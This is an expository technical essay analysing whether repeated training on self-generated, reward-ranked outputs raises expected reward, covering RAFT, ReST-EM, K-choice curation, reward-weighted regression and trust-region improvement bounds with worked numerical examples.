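# Does training on self-generated, reward-ranked data steadily raise expected reward?

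## The loop and the claims made for it

In training on self-generated, reward-ranked data, a machine-learning system produces several candidate outputs, a scoring procedure ranks them, and further training makes outputs like the high-ranked ones more probable. The updated system then produces new candidates, and the cycle repeats. Developers apply this method to language models, image generators, recommendation systems and simulated robots, mostly for tasks where people can recognise a good output more easily than they can specify one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes this form when developers repeat its steps of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the system. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading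 language models of the time.

People who use the loop generally expect its gains to compound, because a better system produces better candidates, and training on the best of them improves the system further. Researchers have proved versions of this, though under conditions that practical loops meet only approximately.

### Terms

A *policy*, π, is the system in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. Suppose an assistant drafts replies declining a dinner invitation, and 60% of its replies are curt, 30% are polite, and 10% are warm and propose another date. The *true reward*, r, is the quantity we actually want to raise. In this example, it is how well the host takes the reply, and the curt, polite and warm replies score 1, 2 and 4. *Expected reward* is the average true reward of the policy's outputs, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.6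 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. A reply that the assistant never writes is outside the policy's *support*, so ranking the assistant's drafts cannot select it.

Nobody has a meter for the feelings of hosts, so developers use a *reward model* instead, a learned function r̂ that scores outputs. They usually train it on *preference pairs*: two outputs for the same input, with a record of which one a person chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices with scores:

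$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\exp \hat r(a)}{\exp \hat r(a) + \exp \hat r(b)}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the warm reply scores 4 and the polite one 2, the formula predicts that people choose the warm one 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

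*Proxy reward* is the score that a loop optimises, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or the policy itself. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training shifts the dinner assistant from 60/30/10 to 37.5/37.5/25, its divergence from the starting policy is about 0.14 nats. *KL-regularised training* maximises expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, so the policy stops changing when any further gain in expected proxy reward would be smaller than the added penalty.

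### One round

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, which is about the plainest version of the loop. The language model generates K replies to each prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps only the best reply to each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, run as it would be on examples written by people, then makes the kept replies more probable, and the updated model answers the next batch. A larger K makes the selection stricter, and a higher sampling temperature makes the candidates more varied. Developers who want a KL penalty can subtract β log(π/π₀) from each reply's score before ranking. Dong and colleagues repeat these steps until the reward converges.

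Their language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and a smaller reward model that agreed with the recorded human choice on 75.48% of held-out pairs. It therefore disagreed on roughly one pair in four. (This is agreement with human choices, which is only an estimate of ranking accuracy in the sense above, since people also choose wrongly.)

Other loops differ mainly in what they do with the ranked outputs:

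- Best-of-n fine-tuning, the rule just described, trains on the top-scoring sample out of n.
- Reward-weighted fitting keeps every sample and weights it by its reward, so that under exact fitting the new probability of an output is the old one times its reward, rescaled to sum to one.
- Policy gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled output more probable, multiplied by its reward, and usually draw fresh samples after each small step.
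- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes winner-loser pairs and raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, each measured against a reference policy, with no separate reward model.

The second rule took the dinner assistant from 60/30/10 to 37.5/37.5/25 and raised expected reward from 1.6 to 2.125. It needs positive rewards, and the size of its step depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to all three rewards means the same step moves the assistant only to about 57/31/12. A Bradley-Terry fit does not determine the zero point, so a developer who uses its scores in reward-weighted fitting is choosing a step size, perhaps without noticing. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. In DPO, the strength of the update varies from pair to pair. The gradient given in *LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is largest where the policy still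 favours the losing response more than the reference does.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) places several of these rules in one scheme, in which each round reweights the policy's samples by some increasing function of reward and then fits the policy to the reweighted samples. Weighting by the reward itself gives the rule in the dinner example, and keeping only the highest-reward sample gives RAFT. In the paper's own version, the model writes many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, an automatic check discards the wrong ones, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. Each round restarts fine-tuning from the original pretrained model, so only the data carry over. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues suspect the cause was overfitting to the small sets of training problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming).

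### Where the ranking comes from

The reward model in RAFT and the answer check in Singh and colleagues' loop both stay fixed throughout, so every round is scored by the same standard. But the policy keeps changing, and a learned reward model may soon have to score outputs unlike any in its training data.

Other developers retrain the reward model on new labels from outside the loop, so each round adds evidence about the true reward. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acts in a game or a robot simulation while people compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long and the reward model trains on all comparisons so far. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a slower cycle for chat assistants. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowd workers compare its outputs, mixed these comparisons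 with the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies. They wanted data on high-scoring outputs because their earlier reward models had been trained on few of them.

A loop can also rank its own samples, without any new evidence from outside. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier method that treats the majority answer among a model's own samples as correct. *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2023) uses no judge. It takes a policy that imitates human dancers, replaces between 2% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and labels the noisier dance as the worse one. A loop is *self-rewarding* when the proxy reward comes from the policy itself or from a signal computed from its outputs.

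Whether a loop has an outside scorer depends on what judges the outputs, not on what produced them. *RRC* (2026) builds its rewards purely from comparisons among a policy's own samples, but a separate reward model decides each comparison, so its loop has an outside scorer.

### From a known reward to a learned one

The guarantee predates the language models. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a learning rule called the relative payoff procedure. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under some conditions the rule is certain to increase the average return, even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. This was unusual because gradient methods ordinarily guarantee improvement only for small steps. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure from 1977 for fitting models with hidden variables.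 The version set out by Singh and colleagues treats "the reward was high" as an observation and the output as its hidden cause, infers which outputs probably produced the high reward, and refits the policy to those outputs.

Peters and Schaal extended the framework to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) gave the first proof that the resulting method reaches the best possible policy rather than only improving. The proof assumes a policy that can represent any distribution exactly, so it does not cover neural networks of finite size.

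All of this work took the reward as given. Researchers had been learning from human rankings since at least 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People labelled less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a new behaviour such as a backflip. RAFT and a related method, ReST, brought reward-ranked fine-tuning to language models in 2023. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReST as separating a stage in which the dataset grows from one in which the policy improves. Dong and colleagues expected each improved model to lead to further gains, but they offered this as motivation and did not prove it.

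*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that expected reward cannot fall from one round to the next if the reweighting is exact and the fit does not get worse. It adds that training with finite samples and stochastic gradients only approximates these conditions. *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (2026), on systems that fill a web page with recommendations, also claims improvement for exact updates. But if the reward is a learned score, even an exact update may not raise the true reward.

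### Four claims

Saying that such a loop "improves the model" can mean at least four things. Here, J(π) is expected true reward, Ĵ(π) is expected proxy reward, and π_t is the policy in round t.

- Proxy reward rises each round: Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t).
- True reward rises each round: J(π_{t+1}) > J(π_t). The slightly weaker statement that J never falls is *monotonic improvement*.
- True reward stays above its starting value: J(π_t) > J(π_0) in every later round.
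- The latest policy beats the previous one: in pairwise comparisons, judges prefer outputs of π_{t+1} to outputs of π_t more than half the time.

The proxy curve is the one developers can watch, and the rule "repeat until the reward converges" refers to it. It can rise while J falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. *Drift* is the underlying movement towards outputs that the proxy favours and the true reward does not. J can also *stall*, meaning it stops rising although better outputs exist. Zhu and colleagues trained their policy for high scores from one reward model and say it is no surprise that it did well on that score, so they also tested it with a second reward model, GPT-4 as a judge, and human raters. The curve becomes even less informative once developers retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues rescale their predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread, so equal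 scores before and after retraining may not mean equal quality.

Staying above the starting reward is a much weaker property than rising every round. A policy whose true reward runs 50, 70, 64, 66 stays above its start, even though it drops after the second value. That may be enough for a developer who will test every checkpoint and release the best one. It offers little assurance for a loop that will run unattended for twenty rounds, because no one can tell from 50, 70, 64 how far the reward will fall.

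Pairwise wins can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, even though they seem the most solid of the four kinds of evidence because they need no numerical score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three policies, each of which produces three outputs with equal probability. Suppose each output's number is its true reward, and judges always prefer the output with the higher number.

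| Policy | True reward of its outputs | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A |

Each policy beats the next in five of the nine possible pairings. In a loop that moves from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, the new policy therefore wins every round indefinitely, while expected reward stays at 5. A winning step can also lower expected reward. If the 9 in policy A becomes 8.5, the nine outputs keep their order, so every win rate stays the same and A still beats B, but the step from B to A now reduces expected reward from 5 to about 4.83.

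The judge in this example makes no mistakes, so a more accurate one would not help. A win rate counts victories and ignores margins, so it does not reflect that Policy A loses most of its comparisons with C narrowly and wins by more with its one excellent output.

Preferences between single outputs can form a cycle too, when judges disagree. Munos and colleagues construct three judges, each consistent, and three replies such that two judges prefer the first reply to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent this cycle because they give each reply a single number, which puts the replies in a fixed order. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this limitation as its reason for working with preference probabilities directly and treating training as a game between two policies. The aim is then a policy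 that no rival beats more than half the time, which is a stronger requirement than beating the previous policy.

Expected reward can also rise even though the new policy loses to the old one more often than it wins. Munos and colleagues give an example with three replies scored 0, log 9 and log 2, where the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. A policy that gives the first reply two thirds of the time and the second one third has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third reply averages only 0.69 but wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the first policy. Without constraints on the policy, always giving the second reply would be best by either measure. The conflict arises only when something keeps the first two replies in that two-to-one ratio, as a strong KL penalty roughly can.

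## Selection by an exact reward

Suppose that a loop scores every output with the true reward, and that training reproduces the selected distribution perfectly. Each round then multiplies the probability of every output by a weight and rescales the results to sum to one. Write w(y) for the weight of output y, and E_t for an average over the outputs of π_t. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{w(y)\,\pi_t(y)}{E_t[w]}$$

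Its expected reward is E_t[wr] / E_t[w], and subtracting the old expected reward gives

$$E_{t+1}[r] - E_t[r] = \frac{E_t[wr] - E_t[w]\,E_t[r]}{E_t[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(r, w)}{E_t[w]}$$

The covariance on the right is positive when outputs with above-average rewards tend to get above-average weights. It cannot be negative if w is a non-decreasing function of r. For two independently drawn outputs y and y′, the one with the higher reward has at least as large a weight, so (r(y) − r(y′))(w(y) − w(y′)) is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so expected reward cannot fall. Weighting by the reward and keeping only correct answers both give a non-decreasing w. Best-of-n selection does too, because an output's weight depends only on its rank and grows with it.

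Biologists know the identity as one half of Price's equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) splits this change into selection, the covariance of fitness with the trait, and transmission, the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by fitness. Here the trait is the reward, and an output's fitness is w/E_t[w]. When offspring match their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the change equals the covariance, as in the derivation in *The Price Equation Program*. A real model never matches the reweighted distribution exactly. Its transmission term is the expected reward of the trained policy minus that of the reweighted distribution, and it can be positive or negative.

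Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of the best-fit straight line of weight against reward, multiplied by the variance of reward. This holds even when the line fits poorly. With w = r the slope is 1, so the gain in a round is Var_t(r) / E_t[r]. The gain is therefore zero when all of a policy's outputs earn the same reward, however good the scorer is.

### Four outputs over four rounds

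Suppose a policy produces outputs A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 2, 4 and 0. Each sampled output is selected with probability proportional to its reward.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 | 2.08 | 1.30 |
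| 2 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0 | 2.70 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0 | 3.25 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0 | 3.60 | 0.70 |

Expected reward tends to 4, the reward of C. An output gains probability only while its weight is above the average weight. The average passes B's weight of 2 after one round, so B gains probability in the first round and loses it in every later one. Expected reward rises by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in the first four rounds. The second rise is larger than the first because the variance grew as C went from rare to fairly common. Shrinking gains late in a run needn't mean that anything has gone wrong, because even a perfect loop's gains shrink as the variance runs out.

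The result rests on four conditions:

- The reward is exact. If the weights follow a learned score r̂, the numerator becomes Cov_t(r, w(r̂)), which can be negative. A scorer that wrongly gave D the top score would move the policy towards D by the same arithmetic.
- Samples are unlimited. Twenty samples from the starting policy contain no C about 15% of the time, and a model that fitted such a batch exactly would never produce C again. Its expected reward could not pass 2.
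- The model can represent the reweighted distribution, and training finds it.
- The inputs stay the same. The identity holds for each prompt separately, so the average over prompts also rises, provided that the prompts keep their proportions. Switching to harder prompts can lower the average even while the policy improves on every one of them.

The algebra also assumes that π_t produced all the candidates. This assumption fails when several models train on each other's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites work in which such mutual training weakens or reverses the effect of well-meant human selection.

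### Picking one of K samples

Weighting by reward requires knowing the reward's numerical value. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which that value is unknown. Its motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which later models may train on.

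In their model, the policy draws K samples and a person picks sample y_k with probability proportional to exp r(y_k). This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to K. The next policy trains on the picks alone. The weight of an output under this rule is

$$H_t(y) = E\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

where the average runs over K − 1 rivals drawn from π_t. The weight cannot exceed K, so with four pictures on offer no picture can more than quadruple its probability in a round. A small K therefore keeps the steps short.

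Ferbach and colleagues' Lemma 2.1 covers large K, where the sum over rivals settles near its average and the weight tends to exp r(y) / E_t[exp r]. On the four outputs above, one round raises expected reward from 1.56 to 1.84 with K = 2, and to 2.93 in the limit of large K.

That limit connects the loop to KL-regularised training. After t rounds the weights have multiplied, so π_t is proportional to π₀ exp(t r). Now take the KL-regularised objective and rearrange it:

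$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes π* sum to one. Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*. Comparing the two formulas gives β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking and retraining therefore end at the same policy as KL-regularised training with a coefficient of 0.1, although the loop contains no penalty. Each extra round corresponds to a smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the starting policy. Selection proportional to reward has the same structure with log r in place of r, because r^t = exp(t log r). The last row of the table is therefore the result of KL-regularised training on log r with a coefficient of 1/4.

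For any K of at least 2, Lemma 2.2 puts a floor under the gain:

$$E_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; E_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r_* is the highest reward within reach of the starting policy (strictly, the smallest upper bound on its rewards). The proof compares the picked sample with the average of the K candidates. Writing a_i for exp r(y_i), the expected advantage of the pick within one batch is

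$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_i - a_j)^2}{K\sum_i a_i}$$

The denominator is at most K² exp r_*. Each squared difference has an expected value of twice the variance, and there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the bound. (Some inequality signs in the appendix's proof are reversed, but the proof works once they are corrected.) The bound can be loose. On the four outputs with K = 2, it guarantees a rise of at least 1.94 in E[e^r], and the actual rise is 3.96.

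The lemma concerns the average of e^r, which can rise while average reward falls. If a policy goes from always earning 2 to earning 0 or 3 with equal chance, E[e^r] rises from 7.4 to 10.5 but expected reward falls from 2 to 1.5. The covariance identity rules this out for the K-choice loop. H_t averages to one, so the change in expected reward is Cov_t(r, H_t). This covariance is at least zero because H_t(y) never decreases as r(y) increases, which Ferbach and colleagues show inside the proof of a later lemma.

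Since E[e^r] can never exceed exp r_*, the gains have a finite sum. The lemma relates each gain to a variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and shrink to zero. The loop leaves a policy unchanged only if all its outputs have the same reward. In principle that reward could be mediocre, but the probability of outputs with reward near r_* never falls from one round to the next, so a loop that starts with positive probability on such outputs cannot converge to a lower reward.

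If the starting policy gives positive probability to outputs with reward r_*, the loop converges to the starting policy restricted to those outputs and rescaled (Theorem 2.1). Outputs that tie for best keep their original relative probabilities, because the weight depends only on reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to people whose preferences differ and recovers the same limit when individual fluctuations are zero.

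Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, simulated choices kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. The reward was five times the probability that a fixed classifier gave to the class "airplane", so the loop optimised exactly the quantity the researchers measured. Over ten rounds the average reward rose every time, and the generator came to produce almost nothing but aeroplanes. The reward rose in this experiment even though two of the conditions were not met, since samples were finite and the generator was an ordinary neural network. In another run they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. That reward nominally favours no class, but the class proportions grew steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes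 than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly even.

### Reward-weighted regression

Many tasks involve a sequence of actions, and an early action affects which situations come later. Reward-weighted regression handles this by giving action a in state s the weight Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the current policy, with later rewards discounted. The average of Q over the policy's actions is V(s), and the exact update is

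$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) = \pi_t(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

In a single state, the identity gives a gain of Var(Q)/V(s), but only for a policy that follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one. Štrupl and colleagues prove that following the new policy at every step gives an expected return at least as high as the old policy's from every state, and strictly higher from any state where Q varied across the old policy's actions. This also addresses the condition about unchanged inputs. The new policy visits different states, but because the result holds from every state, the change in visits cannot cancel the gain.

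The convergence proof requires strictly positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and exact representation, which neural networks lack. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but with continuous ones it can shrink more slowly. In a test on a small grid of four rooms, the exact update converged smoothly to the best route from 100 random starting policies.

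In the four-output example, the ratio between rewards sets the rate of improvement. B's reward is 2 and C's is 4, so the odds of B against C halve in every round. Once A is rare, the gap between the expected reward and 4 roughly halves each round as well. Adding 10 to all the rewards, which shortened the dinner assistant's step, would multiply the odds of B against C by 12/14 per round instead. The theorem requires positive rewards, and adding a constant to make them positive can therefore delay the result considerably.

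Many practical versions use the exponential of the return, which is always positive. Štrupl and colleagues show that such a transformation can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal. Randomness in the return can cause this. For example, if one action always returns 2 and another returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, the first has the higher average return but the second has the higher average exponential. The problem does not arise when each output has one fixed reward.

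### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues call their loop ReST-EM, and its rewards are 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Reweighting by reward is the expectation step, and it yields the target distribution q that the model then has to fit. Their guarantee concerns a lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward (when the weight is the reward itself). The bound is exact just after the expectation step, so one can restate the guarantee as

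$$\log E_{t+1}[r] - \log E_t[r] \;\ge\; E_q\big[\log \pi_{t+1}(y) - \log \pi_t(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side measures how much more probable the new model makes the selected outputs than the old model did. This result requires weaker conditions than the covariance identity, since expected reward cannot fall as long as the fit to q improves at all, even if the model is too small to match q.

Two practical choices in ReST-EM depart from the proof. First, each round restarts from the pretrained model, which does not ensure a better fit than the previous round's policy had. Second, Singh and colleagues keep at most ten correct solutions per problem, out of 32 samples in mathematics and 64 in programming, so that easy problems do not fill the training set. This cap changes the weights. Štrupl and colleagues' analysis points to the same difficulty with easy problems. When the model cannot fit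 everything, reward-weighted fitting gives the most weight to common situations that already go well.

With a pass-fail reward, if the policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance of reward is p(1 − p), and the covariance identity gives a gain of p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. An exact update would therefore raise the success rate to 100% in a single round on every problem that the policy ever solves. In the experiments, performance on the training problems instead rose roughly linearly over several rounds. In Price's terms, transmission offset much of the gain from selection.

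No selection takes place on test problems, so any gain there comes from transmission, as training on some problems carries over to others. That gain is not guaranteed. In mathematics, the largest model reached 41% on the test set after two rounds and 41.9% after three. In programming, test performance fell in the second round while training performance kept rising. Singh and colleagues also tried a single round with three times as many samples, which reached 40.3% in mathematics. Fresh samples from an improved policy may therefore help more than extra samples from the old one, but the difference is small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat such runs to measure the noise.

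### Lost variety and missing outputs

Selection by reward uses up the variance in reward that it depends on. In the exact theory, the only outputs that disappear are those that score lower on the one reward in use, though a different reward might rank them higher. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) treats selection by a single reward as the cause of collapse in loops that start with broad support, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards so that no single one decides which outputs survive.

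Equally good outputs can disappear too. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses language models trained with a correct pass-fail reward that settle on a few solutions to a problem and neglect other valid ones. Exact reweighting would preserve the relative proportions of those solutions, so the loss must come from something exact reweighting leaves out. Limited sampling is enough to cause it. If two correct solutions start equally common and each round fits a finite batch, chance shifts their shares slightly each round, and nothing corrects the shifts. Eventually one solution disappears, much as small populations lose gene variants that don't affect survival. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares several training rules and finds that how diversity declines depends on the rule.

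Researchers usually measure this loss with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and expected reward under a pass-fail check is the case k = 1. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k at higher k falls. Raising one problem's success probability from 5% to 60% adds 55 points to its pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@100, which was already above 99%. If another problem meanwhile falls from 1% to 0.1%, its pass@1 hardly changes, but its pass@100 drops from 63% to about 10%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, test pass@1 levelled off after the first few passes through the data, while pass@k at high k kept falling. It attributes this to training that continues long after it has stopped helping, and warns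 against concluding from the average decline that the model has gained no new reasoning ability. Singh and colleagues found no such decline, perhaps because they ran only a few rounds and restarted each from the pretrained model. Their trained model beat the original at every k they tested, most clearly at k = 1.

The other limitation concerns outputs outside the policy's support. If a fifth output with reward 10 had zero probability at the start, the four-output loop would still converge to 4. Language models rarely assign an output exactly zero probability, so the practical limit matters more. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore defines support by whether a realistic number of samples would contain a correct answer. Under K-choice with K = 4, an output that starts at one in a billion needs at least ten rounds to reach one in a thousand, even with unlimited samples. A batch of 50,000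 would almost certainly not contain it, so selection could not act on it. Training on other outputs can still raise its probability, and *The Invisible Leash* describes training that brings correct answers from negligible to observable probability under its definition. The covariance identity does not account for such gains, because they depend on the model failing to reproduce the selected distribution exactly.

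## How the update itself can stall or overshoot

A trained network only approximates the reweighted distribution, and in tasks with several steps, changing its behaviour also changes the situations it encounters. So even when the reward is correct, updates can make the policy worse or leave it mediocre for a very long time.

### When a policy changes its own inputs

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road, which earns 1, or a footbridge. Walking across the bridge earns 2, and running across earns 0 because the robot falls in. The current policy takes the bridge 1% of the time and always walks there, so its expected reward is 1.01. Its training data contain very few crossings, all of them successful. A network shares parameters between situations, so an update on these data might produce a robot that always takes the bridge but runs across it, which would reduce its expected reward to 0.

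Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that accounts for such losses exactly, now known as the performance difference lemma. It uses the *advantage* A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which measures how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average choice there. J now stands for expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For any two policies π and π′,

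$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here ρ_π′(s) is the expected number of visits that the new policy pays to state s, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. (Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ, so their version has a different constant.)

To prove it, we follow the new policy and compute r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t) at each step. The expected value of this quantity is the advantage A_π(s_t, a_t). When we add up the steps with their discounts, every V_π term cancels except the one for the starting state, which leaves the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's.

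Without discounting, the robot's choice of the bridge has an advantage of 2 − 1.01 = 0.99, and running on the bridge has an advantage of 0 − 2 = −2. The new policy makes both choices every time, so expected reward changes by 0.99 − 2 = −1.01.

Before the update, however, developers only have data from the states that the old policy visits. They therefore replace ρ_π′ with ρ_π, which gives the *surrogate gain*:

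$$G(\pi') = \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

The old robot is on the bridge only 1% of the time, so the surrogate gain is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. The surrogate predicts that expected reward will nearly double, but it actually falls to zero.

The replacement would be harmless if the new policy chose at least as well as the old one in every state, because then no term in either sum could be negative. This is why the exact reward-weighted update of Štrupl and colleagues always improves the policy. But Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that estimation and approximation errors will typically make the expected advantage negative in some states.

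### How large a step the theory permits

Schulman and colleagues limit the damage by limiting how far the policy moves:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; G(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this bound, ε is the largest absolute advantage |A_π(s, a)| of any action in any state. The step size α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which equals the share of probability that has moved from some actions to others.

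The penalty contains α squared because it multiplies the probability that the two policies have diverged by the size of the new policy's average advantage, and the bounds on both grow with α. If the policies run side by side, coupled so that in a shared state they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α, the probability that they have diverged by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. In any single state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in size, because the old policy's average advantage is zero and only a share α of the probability has moved. Using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's therefore introduces an error of at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)^t) at step t, and the discounted sum of these errors is no more than the penalty above.

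If a developer maximises the right-hand side in every round, expected reward never falls. Leaving the policy unchanged makes the right-hand side zero, so its maximum is never negative.

The steps this permits are tiny, though. The average advantage in a state is at most 2αε and the discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ). It can exceed the penalty only if

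$$\alpha < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.005, so the policy may move at most half a percent of its probability in any state. The bound can guarantee a gain of at most ε/(4γ) in one round, about a quarter of the largest advantage, and only when α is half the limit.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps of the size their theory recommends "would be very small". In practice they limit the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states visited, and maximise the surrogate gain within that limit. If the limit were 0.01 nats in every state, α could reach about 0.07, some fourteen times the largest value at which the bound can guarantee an improvement for γ = 0.99.

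A rarely visited state such as the bridge counts for little in an average. But it can become common only if the policy changes in the states that lead there, and those changes do count, so limiting the average divergence can still guard against the robot's accident. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves an improvement bound that penalises the average divergence instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses a similar bound to derive the most reward that a step within a given KL limit could lose.

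These larger steps usually work. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and other policies to play Atari games from screen images. They report that reward tended to rise monotonically with little tuning. The bound therefore identifies steps that are certainly safe but gives little indication of how large a step can be before reward falls. It also assumes exact advantages, which a network can only estimate. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), two established methods with a guarantee for each step, including Kakade and Langford's, still lack versions that keep the guarantee when a fitted function replaces a table of values. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still starts from the same bound for agents built on language models.

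### When a whole answer is one action

Most of the loops described so far score a complete answer to a prompt, so we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. The policy does not influence which prompts are drawn, so each state occurs equally often under the old and new policies. The surrogate gain therefore equals the true gain for a step of any size. The bound gives the same result because, with no later steps, we can set γ to 0 and the penalty vanishes. The gain then reduces to the covariance identity, averaged over prompts.

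The penalty returns once a model calls tools or holds a conversation, because its earlier actions then affect what it reads later.

Whole-answer loops can still overshoot for other reasons. Policy gradient methods adjust a score θ(y) for each output, with π(y) proportional to exp θ(y). If every output has its own freely adjustable score, the slope of expected reward with respect to θ(y) is π(y)(r(y) − J), the output's probability times its advantage. A step of size η along this slope multiplies each output's probability by

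$$w(y) = \exp\big(\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)\big)$$

before rescaling. This weight is above 1 for outputs with above-average reward and below 1 for those with below-average reward. Its covariance with reward cannot be negative, so with exact slopes even an enormous step cannot lower expected reward.

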